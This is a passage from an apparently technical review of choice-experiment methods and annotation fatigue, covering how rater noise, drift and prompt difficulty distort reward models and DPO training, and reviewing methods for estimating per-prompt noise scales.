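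Swait and Adamowicz (1997), in *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, looked for such changes in the answers of 280 grocery shoppers, who each received 16 tasks about frozen orange juice. They used a latent class model, in which a shopper is in one of several unobserved decision states in each task, and each state has its own taste coefficients. The probability of each state depends on the entropy of the current task and on the total entropy of the tasks before it, which they used as a measure of accumulated mental effort.

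A model with three states had the best balance of fit and simplicity. In the state that was most likely at the start, shoppers used brand, grade, sweetness, package size and price. As entropy accumulated, a second state became more likely, in which they relied mainly on brand and sweetness, avoiding the generic brand and sweetened juice. In the third state, only a few attributes of particular brands had significant effects, but many coefficients were so imprecise that shoppers may have used others too.

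The model fixes the scale at 1 in every state, so a pure increase in noise would also appear as a new state, with smaller coefficients. This bias is the opposite of a heteroscedastic logit's. But a pure increase in noise cannot explain these results, because a change in scale would have multiplied the coefficients of grade and sweetness by the same positive number. For the generic brand, the coefficient of grade went from 2.29 in the initial state to 0.39 in the brand-and-sweetness state, while that of sweetness went from 0.91 to −6.59.

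It is less clear that shoppers moved steadily towards simpler rules. Swait and Adamowicz point out that they estimated the probability of each state, not the switches between states. The published coefficients also imply that the effect of accumulated entropy peaks when it reaches about 7, roughly halfway through the survey, and that the shift reverses in the second half.

Another simple rule is to keep things as they are. Boxall, Adamowicz and Moon (2009) studied this rule in *Complexity in choice experiments*, using two Canadian surveys about caribou and forests. The Alberta survey had 519 respondents and eight tasks, and the Saskatchewan survey had 192 respondents and 16 tasks. Every task offered the current situation and two alternatives.

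Each additional attribute on which just one option differed from the others raised the odds of choosing the current situation by 33% in Alberta and 20% in Saskatchewan. These odds also rose between the first task and the last, by a factor of 2.3 in Alberta and 1.4 in Saskatchewan. If a model omitted this shift, an analyst could mistake it for a fall in scale, because the attributes would seem to matter less.

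Boxall and colleagues kept the scale constant in their main models. They also tried to let the error variance change, but had trouble getting those models to converge. The tentative results suggested that variance depended on task position but not on the number of attribute differences. If so, complexity changed which option people fell back on without making their choices noisier, while task position may have done both.

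The interpretation has large consequences for policy. In Alberta, the estimated value of a caribou programme was −$301 per household per year when attachment to the current situation was treated entirely as a preference, and $94 when it was ignored. Removing only the part of this attachment due to complexity and task position gave $260, with a standard deviation of $129.

These surveys were not designed to test complexity, and the current situation always came first in the list, so some respondents may have chosen it out of habit. Others may have used it to protest against forest policy. The meta-analysis *Choosing not to choose* partly supports both explanations, because status quo effects were less common when researchers made the choices less demanding and when they excluded protest answers.

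### Different tasks and different people

Unbalanced content can change the estimated scale if the utility function is slightly wrong. If apple buyers care less about the second 10 kroner of a price difference than about the first, and the late tasks use larger differences than the early ones, a model with a linear price effect will give a lower estimated scale for the late tasks. The way the software selected pairs in the Dutch train survey could have had a similar effect.

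The estimated scale can also change because different people are answering. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* reports a survey about food technology in which the people who agreed to a retest had answered more consistently the first time than the others. A researcher who compared everyone's first answers with the retest volunteers' second answers could mistake the lower scale in the first survey for an effect of inexperience.

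For example, suppose half the respondents pick the better option 90% of the time and the other half 75%. If half of the less consistent group drop out, the overall share rises from 82.5% to 85%. In a model with one scale for everyone, the scale would appear to rise by 12%. Dropout could also hide fatigue among those who stay. Comparing early and late answers from only the people who finished avoids this problem, although the result may not apply to those who left.

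### Random order and crossed designs

Shuffling the tasks balances their content across positions, but tastes or decision rules can still change, as some coefficients did in the randomised surveys that Hess, Hensher and Daly analysed.

To separate the effects of difficulty and position, researchers can cross them, which means placing both easy and hard tasks early and late in the survey. The scale function can then include both causes and their interaction:

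μ = exp(θ₁ × hard + θ₂ × late + θ₃ × hard × late)

Here "hard" equals 1 for hard tasks and "late" equals 1 for late tasks, and both are 0 otherwise. A negative θ₃ would mean that the scale falls more over the survey in hard tasks than in easy ones. If all the hard tasks came late, the data could not separate any of these effects.

Crossing also helps to detect new decision rules. If both halves contain tasks where the cheaper apartment is closer and tasks where it is further away, an analyst can compare how choices change in each kind of task. Extra noise should shrink the log odds by the same factor in each kind that has a clear favourite, and leave even splits even.

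In the orange juice survey, the effect of accumulated difficulty is hard to distinguish from that of having answered more questions, because total entropy rose at nearly the same rate in all eight versions of the questionnaire. Researchers could separate the two by giving some people an easy first half and others a hard one, followed by the same tasks for everyone. If the two groups then answered the second half differently, the difficulty of the first half would be the cause. Boxall and colleagues likewise recommend building variation in complexity into the survey from the start.

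### Asking the same question twice

Repeated identical tasks show whether disagreement comes from differences between people or from variation within each person's answers. In the example with two taste groups, the chance of a repeated answer, calculated as for the retests at the start, is 79% for people with a gap of +2 and 61% for people with a gap of −1, or 70% on average. If everyone instead shared the pooled probability of 57.5%, only 51% would repeat their answer:

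| Respondents | Share choosing option 1 | Gap in a single-taste model | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at +0.50, scale 1 | 62.2% | 0.50 | 53% |
| Half at +2, half at −1, scale 1 | 57.5% | 0.30 | 70% |
| Everyone at +0.50, scale about 0.60 | 57.5% | 0.30 | 51% |

The second and third rows look identical in a survey that asks each question once. If the survey repeats questions, about fifty respondents would usually be enough to tell them apart. The first two rows show that people can become more consistent even while the estimated scale falls.

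To test whether noise increases during a survey, researchers need to repeat questions within the early part and within the late part, then compare how often the repeated answers agree in each part. Both parts should use the same questions, given early to some respondents and late to others, because agreement also depends on how close the options are. Comparing a person's early answer with their late answer is less useful, since their tastes may have changed in between.

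Repetition also relies on assumptions, most importantly that people don't remember their first answer. If 38% of respondents remembered and copied it, agreement in the third row of the table would rise from 51% to 70%, the same as in the second. A longer interval makes remembering less likely but gives tastes more time to change. Mørkbak and Olsen waited two weeks, which is not possible in a test of fatigue within one sitting. Placing other tasks between the repetitions helps, and if memory affects the early and late parts equally, it is less likely to distort the comparison between them.

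The calculation also assumes that the errors in a person's two answers are independent. People would look more consistent if a passing mood affected both answers, or if a photograph that the model ignores did. Researchers can use repeated choices to separate stable influences from momentary ones, but not to tell whether a stable influence is a taste or an attribute missing from the model.

Agreement also does not prove that people paid attention. A respondent who always ticks the option on the left will repeat every answer. Swapping the positions of the options in the second version exposes this habit, but not the habit of always choosing the current situation. Researchers can detect that second habit by adding a task in which one alternative is better than the current situation in every respect.

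## Long annotation sessions

Most of the surveys described so far had between 8 and 16 choice tasks, but people who compare model responses for a living may do it for hours a day over several weeks. Evidence on such long stretches comes mainly from annotation, in which people label texts or images, and most of it concerns single items rather than comparisons.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people recruited online to read prompts with two model responses each and choose the more helpful response. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students judge the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical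 Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. One of the jobs was to check questions and answers about images. The table compares these with the Danish honey survey from the discussion of response time:

| Study | Judgements per person | Material for each judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Danish honey survey | 12 | a few attributes of each jar |
| de Langis and colleagues | 10 | a prompt and two responses, 356 words on average |
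| Abdulmumin and colleagues | 3,565 | one tweet |
| Hata and colleagues, image checks | about 9,000 (median of regular workers) | an image, a question and an answer |

The longest sequences studied involve very short items, and the only study with realistic response comparisons stopped at ten comparisons. A rater who judged 40 such comparisons an hour for six hours would read about 85,000 words. Most of the survey evidence ends at the sixteenth task, which that rater would finish after 24 minutes.

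Much of the learning in surveys seems to happen in the first few tasks, which would be a tiny part of an annotation campaign lasting weeks. But annotators may keep refining their understanding of the guidelines long after they have learned to read the questions.

Survey respondents usually earn the same whatever they answer, while annotators can lose pay if a requester rejects their work. Hata and colleagues tested the effect of this threat by randomly assigning 1,134 workers to a minimum accuracy of 96% or 70%, and by showing only some of them their current score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, but 200 of the 267 workers who had the 96% minimum and could see their score stopped once they fell below it. The minimum affected who stayed much more than how accurately people worked, so quality may remain stable late in a campaign partly because less accurate workers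 have left.

### Sessions and campaigns

If fatigue causes a decline within a session, the decline should disappear after a rest. Drift over a campaign continues from one session to the next, and it can be a change in noise or in annotators' standards. Averages over long periods can hide declines within sessions. If a rater's scale fell from 1 to 0.7 every day and recovered overnight, the weekly average would stay the same.

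To separate the two, an analyst can put both clocks into the scale function:

μ = exp(θ₁ × hours since the last long break + θ₂ × weeks since the start)

This requires several sessions per rater, and it works best if the researchers set the session length. When raters stop as soon as they feel tired, the data from late hours come only from people who were still fresh, and θ₁ will understate fatigue.

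A jump between sessions can look like a gradual trend when the whole sequence is analysed together. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of a rhetorical device in research papers they found annoying. One annotator's share of "annoying" labels was flat within each of two batches labelled on different days, but rose between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% among the most recent papers. The second batch followed an analysis of the first, so the annotator may have come back with a different idea of what to look for.

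Different kinds of error may also change in opposite directions over a session. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) distinguishes slips from mistakes, and predicts that slips will become more common late in a schedule while mistakes will become rarer as annotators learn the categories.

### Falling agreement in the Setswana study

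The three students were native speakers who had trained on 65 tweets. They worked separately through seven batches of 500, giving each tweet one of five labels (positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate). Abdulmumin and colleagues measured their agreement with a version of kappa, which adjusts the share of matching labels for random guessing in the same way as the accuracy measure in the yogurt experiment. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch, where two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets, to 0.60 in the seventh, where they agreed on 68%. More than half of the fall came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64).

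The annotators also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, most consistently for two of the three annotators. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of working on autopilot, but the mix of labels also affects run length. If labels came in random order, in the proportions of the finished dataset, the average run would be 1.62. It would approach 2 in a batch split almost evenly between negative and neutral tweets, even if the annotators considered every tweet carefully.

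Faster labeling does not explain the decline in agreement. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the largest drop came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. The annotators spent no less time on tweets they disagreed about than on the others. Agreement was only slightly lower for longer tweets.

The strongest predictor was the time between the first and the last annotator's label for the same tweet:

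| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time share a context and have similar energy levels. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. The result has at least two other explanations.

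The stage of the campaign could explain a link between timing and agreement. In the first two batches, the labels for a tweet were on average less than a day apart, while in the seventh they were more than 20 days apart. Tweets whose labels were close together therefore come disproportionately from the early weeks, when the training was recent and the students had fewer deadlines. The fifth batch coincided with the end of a university term, and the seventh ran into the end of the semester. Anything that reduced agreement as the campaign went on would produce a link between longer gaps and lower agreement, even if the gaps themselves had no effect.

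The annotators may also have influenced one another. Three people who each take 10 or 20 seconds per tweet will soon be more than a minute apart unless something keeps them at the same pace. Yet all three labelled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, and they agreed almost perfectly on a subjective question. The software hid their labels from one another, but people working side by side can still talk. Agreement reached by talking would not make the labels more accurate.

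Comparing tweets with short and long gaps within the same batch would largely remove the effect of campaign stage. Influence between annotators is harder to detect, because it would produce the same pattern within a batch. An experiment could assign the gaps at random and seat the annotators in different rooms.

Agreement between people also differs from consistency within a person. If one student gradually became stricter about what counts as negative and another more lenient, they would disagree more even if neither became noisier. By far the most common disagreement was between negative and neutral, where a change in strictness would show.

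The Setswana task was classification, which limits how far its results apply to comparison data. A rater who decides which of two tweets is more negative does not need a fixed border between negative and neutral, so a moving border would affect the answers less. The decline is a warning about long campaigns, but its size is weak evidence of how much the scale falls when people compare responses.

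### Campaigns without a decline

By contrast, Hata and colleagues found little change in accuracy among Mechanical Turk workers who had completed at least 100 jobs. Between the beginning and end of each worker's time on a task, the accuracy of image descriptions fell from 97.9% to 96.6%, and that of written questions and answers fell from 88.4% to 87.5%. Workers who checked other people's answers agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end, and they became about 25% faster.

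If every check had involved the same utility gap, a 30% fall in scale would have lowered agreement from 88% to about 80%, which would be easy to see in 2.5 million votes. The data are therefore good evidence against a large decline over a campaign. They are weaker evidence about single sessions, because the analysis combined the beginnings and ends of sessions and the workers could take a break or leave whenever they liked.

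Effort may also decline without lowering accuracy. Image descriptions became more repetitive over time, and about 7% of the workers who wrote them eventually submitted generic phrases that fitted almost any picture but still counted as correct.

Some long annotation projects seem to improve the annotators. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026), 25 people labelled dialogues for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 texts in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the fourth. The average time per text fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, and annotators felt more competent. Agreement rose slightly among the experts and hardly changed among the others. Annotators also rated their workload about a fifth higher at the end, so learning and strain can increase together.

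Their standards changed as well. They applied almost the same number of labels in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but in the later round they marked the technique "liking" 25% less often and "labeling" 46% more often. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that annotators replaced a vague category with more specific ones. A language model given 30 examples from the later round recognised the techniques slightly better than one given the earlier labels, with average overlap scores of 0.536 and 0.521. However, the test labels came from the middle of the campaign, after a session in which annotators could ask questions about the first round. The model given the later labels may have done better because those labels followed the same conventions as the test labels, whether or not those conventions were better.

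### Evidence from response comparisons

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that most public evidence about strain in annotation work comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference ranking. Comparison studies do indicate how noisy the answers are before any fatigue. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and less often when they had originally called it only slightly better. If all the pairs had the same utility gap and nobody could answer "about the same", 68% would correspond to choosing the better response 80% of the time.

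Long sessions could change how much of each response annotators read. De Langis and colleagues recorded what annotators read by blurring the text and having them uncover it with the mouse. Annotators often decided before finishing the responses, and they skipped more words towards the end of the responses, especially the one they rejected. They read about as much when they agreed with one another as when they disagreed, so skimming did not obviously harm their answers. The study did not examine whether skipping increased over the ten comparisons. If skipping does increase over hundreds of comparisons, annotators will give less weight late in the session to the end of a long response, and so to errors such as a wrong conclusion.

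Public comparison data rarely allow researchers to check whether raters' answers change over a long session. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the most widely used datasets lack repeated items or information about time. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, timestamps are often available, but rater identifiers are less reliable, and records of breaks, workload and time on task are usually missing. Without an identifier, researchers cannot use a timestamp to tell whether an answer was a rater's fifth of the day or two-hundredth.

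LMSYS (2023), which ran the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations with votes, anonymised user identifiers and timestamps, so researchers could reconstruct the order of each user's votes. But visitors write their own prompts and leave when they like, so their later votes differ from their earlier ones in content as well as position.

LMArena (2025), as the site was later called, published 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, when it also introduced a new interface. A change in votes over those months could come from the interface rather than the voters.

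### What a falling scale does to a reward model

Suppose the scale is 1 in the first half of every session and 0.7 in the second, and the true utility gap between two responses is 1.5. Raters choose the better response 81.8% of the time in the first half and 74.1% in the second. A reward model that ignores position in the session learns a gap of 1.5 if such prompts always come in the first half and 1.05 if they always come in the second. If coding prompts fill the first half and poetry prompts the second, the model will treat the same difference in quality as 30% smaller in poetry.

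With random order, each type of prompt appears equally often in both halves. The average share is 77.9%, which gives a learned gap of ln(0.779/0.221), or about 1.26, for coding and poetry alike. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| True gap | Learned if always early | Learned if always late | Learned with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
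| 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.10 | 2.47 |

Randomising thus prevents a false difference between prompt types, but every gap still shrinks by 15% to 18%.

The nearly uniform shrinkage is the less serious problem. When developers tune a language model with a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that, in the ideal case, tuning multiplies the original probability of each response by a number proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Shrinking all rewards by 16% therefore has the same effect as raising λ by 19%, and developers who adjust λ based on the results will compensate without knowing it. But no single λ can correct a gap that is too small for poetry and right for coding.

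A scale term for position can remove the shrinkage itself. Instead of fitting σ(r₁ − r₂) to every answer, the developers fit

P(1 over 2) = σ(exp(θ × late) × (r₁ − r₂))

where "late" is 1 in the second half of a session and 0 in the first. In the example, θ is ln 0.7, or −0.36, and the model recovers the true gap of 1.5. This works only if similar prompts appear in both halves and raters value the same things throughout.

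Discarding the late answers would also remove the shrinkage, but in the example it would lose almost 40% of the information. The late answers are the second half of the session, and each carries about 63% as much information as an early one, by the formula used earlier for attribute overlap.

### Noise, lapses and changing standards

Late answers can get worse in ways other than a lower scale. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who considers some comparisons carefully and answers the rest by flipping a coin. They mention exhaustion as one reason for poor annotations. Raters may also begin to favour a different kind of response, which would be a change in taste.

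These possibilities affect different comparisons. Suppose that late in a session, the scale falls to 0.7, or raters flip a coin in 24% of comparisons, or they start to value a warm tone by half a unit of utility. The table shows how often they would choose response 1:

| Response 1 is | Early | Late, scale 0.7 | Late, 24% coin flips | Late, taste for warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equally good but warmer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 62% |
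| better by 1.5, equally warm | 82% | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| better by 5, equally warm | 99% | 97% | 87% | 99% |

Very easy comparisons can distinguish a lower scale from coin flips, unlike ordinary comparisons such as the one in the second row. A rater who still gets nearly all the easy comparisons right is probably not flipping coins. A change in taste shows up most clearly between equally good responses that differ in one respect, because a rater who chose each response half the time would still do so under either a lower scale or coin flips.

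The difference matters because noise shrinks reward gaps, whereas a shared change in taste moves them in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. In one of their illustrations, strained raters provide 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the response they favour, which raises the overall probability of choosing it by 3 points. Starting from an even split, this creates a reward gap of 0.12 where there should be none. If λ is 0.1, tuning would multiply the odds of the favoured response over the other by 3.3.

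Averaging over more raters would not remove this bias if they work under the same conditions. Shared conditions would also correlate the raters' answers, so they would provide less information than the same number of independent answers. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the average would be only about as precise as one from 48 independent raters.

All these numbers are invented for illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose rater-state bias as a hypothesis and plan how to test it, but they report no data from raters. Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content, and only companies have the records needed to test it. Warm responses from a finished model would be weak evidence for the hypothesis, since its developers may have wanted them.

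Noise can also look like a change in standards when people rate items instead of comparing them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful on a scale from 0 to 100, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. They interpret this as evidence that inconsistency is more than symmetric noise. But random ratings on this scale average 50, so if most of the prompts deserved more than that, annotators who sometimes answered at random would appear more lenient without having different standards.

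### Planning and recording sessions

Each rater should see the prompts in a different random order. If everyone sees the same shuffled list, raters always judge the same prompts when they are tired, so the shuffling achieves little. Researchers can also balance the order so that every type of prompt appears equally often in the first and second halves of a session.

Separate orders also help with the influence of neighbouring items. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed less subjective. Such effects are likely whenever people judge items one at a time against others they have seen or expect to see. In the experiment for *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), for example, workers had to judge each circle's size relative to the whole set before seeing the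 rest, and could not go back. Comparing two responses side by side should reduce the problem, because any change in overall strictness affects both. Random order turns any remaining effect into noise instead of a bias against particular prompts.

Researchers can test whether noise increases within a session by including hidden repeats, with both copies in the same half of the session and the two responses swapped. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of two responses and later saw some pairs again with the responses swapped. Their two ratings were the same in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the aspect, and never differed by more than one point on a five-point scale.

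Twenty-four repeats are enough to spot a very careless annotator, but far too few to measure fatigue. In the example with a gap of 1.5, raters would give the same answer twice 70% of the time in the first half and 62% in the second. Researchers would need about 480 repeated pairs in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Fifty raters could supply them with ten repeats each per half, so repeats are more useful for measuring the average decline than for judging individuals.

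Reference items with agreed answers can also be used to check for drift. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes an image-labelling campaign that included such items in every session. Exact agreement with the reference labels ranged from 45% to 53% across sessions and from 42% to 62% across labellers. Agreement thus seems to have depended at least as much on the labeller as on the session. A fall in agreement would have revealed drift, though the reference labels were only one interpretation of the images.

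Companies can also use repeats to set pay. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a quality threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe quality perfectly, but this loss shrinks faster with more checks when pay rises steadily. A bonus could also encourage raters to keep working when they are too tired to concentrate.

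All of this requires records. For each answer, developers should store an anonymous rater identifier, the session, the answer's position in the session, the start and finish times, and the order in which the responses appeared. Analysts can then use the times to work out when raters took breaks. Developers should also record the version of the guidelines and the interface, so that analysts do not mistake the effect of a change in instructions for drift.

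Ranking several responses at once can shorten sessions by reducing how much raters have to read. At the average lengths in the study by de Langis and colleagues, a prompt with six responses has about 900 words, while showing all 15 possible pairs separately would require about 5,300. But the 15 pairs from a ranking are not independent answers. If the rater builds the ranking from the top, they come from only five successive choices, and training a reward model on them as if they were independent will overstate how much information they provide.

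The lower ranks are also likely to be noisier, as they were in the Stockholm bus survey, and this would shrink the reward gaps between poor responses. Shuffling the prompts cannot correct this, because the worst responses still get the noisiest ranks. Developers can estimate a separate scale for each rank, or ask annotators to pick only the best response and use the time saved for another prompt.

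## Hard prompts in reward-model data

Even a rested rater is less consistent on some prompts than on others. The two responses may be almost equally good, or the difference between them may be hard to detect. The request may be unclear, or raters may want different things from an answer. The last two examples in the table come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of why annotators disagree.

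| Why the prompt is hard | Example | Would a rater give the same answer again? | What a reward model should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal quality | two good pancake recipes | about half the time | a small gap |
| Difference hard to detect | two long proofs, one with a subtle error | often not | a large gap |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | if they read the request the same way again | a gap for each reading |
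| Differing values | acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | usually | a gap for each group of raters |

When raters compare two proofs, they often miss the error that makes one worse, although they would agree on the better proof if they saw it. A noise scale represents this difficulty. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics as areas where even a comparison takes expertise and careful thought.

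An unclear request adds noise only if a rater's reading of it changes from one occasion to the next. If each rater settles on one reading, disagreement between raters is as stable as a difference in values. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

A standard reward model gives each response one score, so it can represent disagreement only by moving the scores closer together, which is correct for the pancake recipes but not for the proofs.

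### What a constant noise scale does

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise scale, q, which is 1/μ in the heteroscedastic logit:

P(1 over 2) = σ((r₁ − r₂) / q)

Suppose two prompts each have a pair of responses with a true gap of 2, but one prompt is twice as noisy. A reward model that assumes q = 1 everywhere would learn the following:

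| | Clear prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 2 | 2 |
| Noise scale q | 1 | 2 |
| Raters pick the better response | 88% | 73% |
| Learned gap | 2 | 1 |
| Tuning multiplies the odds of the better response by | 7.4 | 2.7 |

The factor in the last row is exp(gap/λ), as in the previous section, with a penalty strength λ of 1. If the original model produced both responses equally often, the tuned model would produce the better one 88% of the time on the easier prompt and 73% on the harder one, as often as the raters chose it. The model therefore improves less where raters struggled, even though the difference in quality is the same.

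Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem. It tunes a language model on comparisons without training a separate reward model. Its reward is λ times the change in a response's log probability.

Dividing all of a prompt's rewards by the same q does not change their order, so a developer who generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score would still keep the same response. The distortion matters when the size of the gap between rewards determines how much training changes the language model.

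### Why comparisons alone cannot reveal the scale

Comparisons do not contain enough information to estimate q for each prompt, which would be the obvious remedy. The better response has a 73% chance of being chosen when the reward gap and the noise scale are both 1, both 2 or both 4. Khorasani and colleagues point out that multiplying all of a prompt's rewards and its noise scale by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged.

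Hiring more raters measures the 73% more precisely but doesn't show how much of it reflects the gap between the responses and how much reflects error variance. Adding more responses to the same prompt doesn't help, because error variance scales all the gaps by the same factor. Repeating questions doesn't help either, because the chance of a repeated answer also depends only on the 73%.

Surveys about apples avoid this problem by assuming that organic production is worth the same in every task. Responses to different prompts share no such attribute. A reward model's score depends on both the prompt and the response, and its standards can differ between proofs and poems, so a score gap of 2 need not mean the same thing for both. To separate the gap from the noise, developers need another measure of quality comparable across prompts.

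### Using the strength of preferences

Raters can also report how strongly they prefer a response. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections of human comparisons, record this on a scale from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues convert each strength into a margin, a reward gap that the language model should reach, and train it with

σ((reward gap − margin) / q)

If the margins are known in units of reward, they can sometimes identify the noise scale q. Suppose response A is better than B by 2 and B is better than C by 1, so A is better than C by 3. Suppose also that q is 2 and every margin is 1. The comparison score, which is the expression inside σ, is then 0.5 for A and B, 0 for B and C, and 1 for A and C. Without margins, the first two scores would add up to the third whatever the value of q. Here their sum is 0.5 less than the third. This shortfall equals one margin divided by q,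 so q must be 2.

This fails if the margin between A and C is 2, because the third score is then 0.5, there is no shortfall, and any q would fit. The margins then equal the differences between three fixed numbers (2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C), which the model could absorb into the rewards. Khorasani and colleagues proved that known margins identify the noise scale and the reward gaps if and only if no such set of numbers exists.

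Real data rarely meet this condition. A single pair of different responses with one margin can't meet it, and only one pair is available for 6,764 of the 6,765 prompts used from HelpSteer2 and 22,112 of the 22,756 from HelpSteer3. Excluding records that compare a response with itself, the condition holds for no prompts in HelpSteer2 and 12 in HelpSteer3. The theorem also assumes the comparison scores are known, but raters provide only their choices and the strength of their preferences.

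Their practical method therefore estimates the noise scale from what similar prompts have in common:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups.
2. Use each pilot to calculate reward gaps for the group it hasn't seen.
3. Fit a small neural network that predicts q from features of the prompt. A prompt tends to get a larger q if the pilot's gap falls short of the margin, and a smaller q if it exceeds the margin.
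4. Fix these scales and train the final model with them.

The network can only produce scales between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1. In one version of the method, Khorasani and colleagues also divide each response's change in log probability by its length. They compared the resulting 8-billion-parameter models with one trained by ordinary DPO, using another reward model as the judge:

| Training method | Wins against DPO, 400 prompts | Wins against DPO, 800 prompts |
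|---|---|---|
| Margins, constant scale | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margins, learned scale | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Margins and length correction, constant scale | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margins and length correction, learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The learned scale added six to nine percentage points with the length correction but only about one without it. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a different automated judge, the learned scale raised the win rate from 17.8% to 21.6%. These results come from one training run per method, and no people judged the responses.

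The method's better responses don't show that it measured rater noise. Khorasani and colleagues warn that the fitted scale may reflect uncertain annotators, difficult tasks or unclear requests, but also errors in the pilot models that have no clear interpretation. They prove that a prompt can receive a larger scale merely because its responses vary more in length, so they added the length correction. In another example, the fitting procedure favors different scales for two prompts with identical data.

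The meaning of the strength labels is also uncertain. In HelpSteer3, when all the other annotators of a pair agreed on the winner, the remaining annotator chose the same response 96% of the time if the others' preferences were weak and every time if they were strong. Strength is therefore informative, but a rater may call a response much better either because the difference is large or because it is easy to see. If strength partly reflects certainty, the margins already depend on the noise they are supposed to help measure.

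Raters could instead say which of two preferences is stronger, even when the preferences concern different prompts, as Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. Their answers would show how reward gaps compare across prompts without requiring raters to use a numerical scale consistently. But the labels in the paper's experiments have so far come from language models, and people might still confuse how strong a preference is with how certain they are of it.

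### Two quality thresholds per response

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use ratings of individual responses. In their model, the utility of a response has a normal distribution with its own mean r and standard deviation s. The probability of preferring response 1 is

P(1 over 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes nothing, so comparisons alone can't identify them.

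Fang and colleagues add two questions about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Each question corresponds to a fixed threshold of utility. With thresholds at 0 and 2, the share of judgements above each one would be:

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Above 0 | Above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear prompt, better response | 2 | 1 | 98% | 50% |
| Clear prompt, worse response | 0 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
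| Hard prompt, better response | 2 | 2 | 84% | 50% |
| Hard prompt, worse response | 0 | 2 | 50% | 16% |

To recover the mean and standard deviation, one converts the two shares into normal scores, z₁ and z₂. For thresholds τ₁ and τ₂,

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

For the better response to the hard prompt, 84% and 50% correspond to scores of 1 and 0, so s and r are both 2. Raters prefer this response 76% of the time, compared with 92% for the clear prompt, but the gap calculated from the thresholds is 2 for both prompts.

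This works if the thresholds mean the same thing for every prompt. If raters are more lenient on hard questions, for example by calling a mediocre proof good, the estimated means will be wrong. Raters' threshold answers must also reflect the same uncertain judgements as their comparisons.

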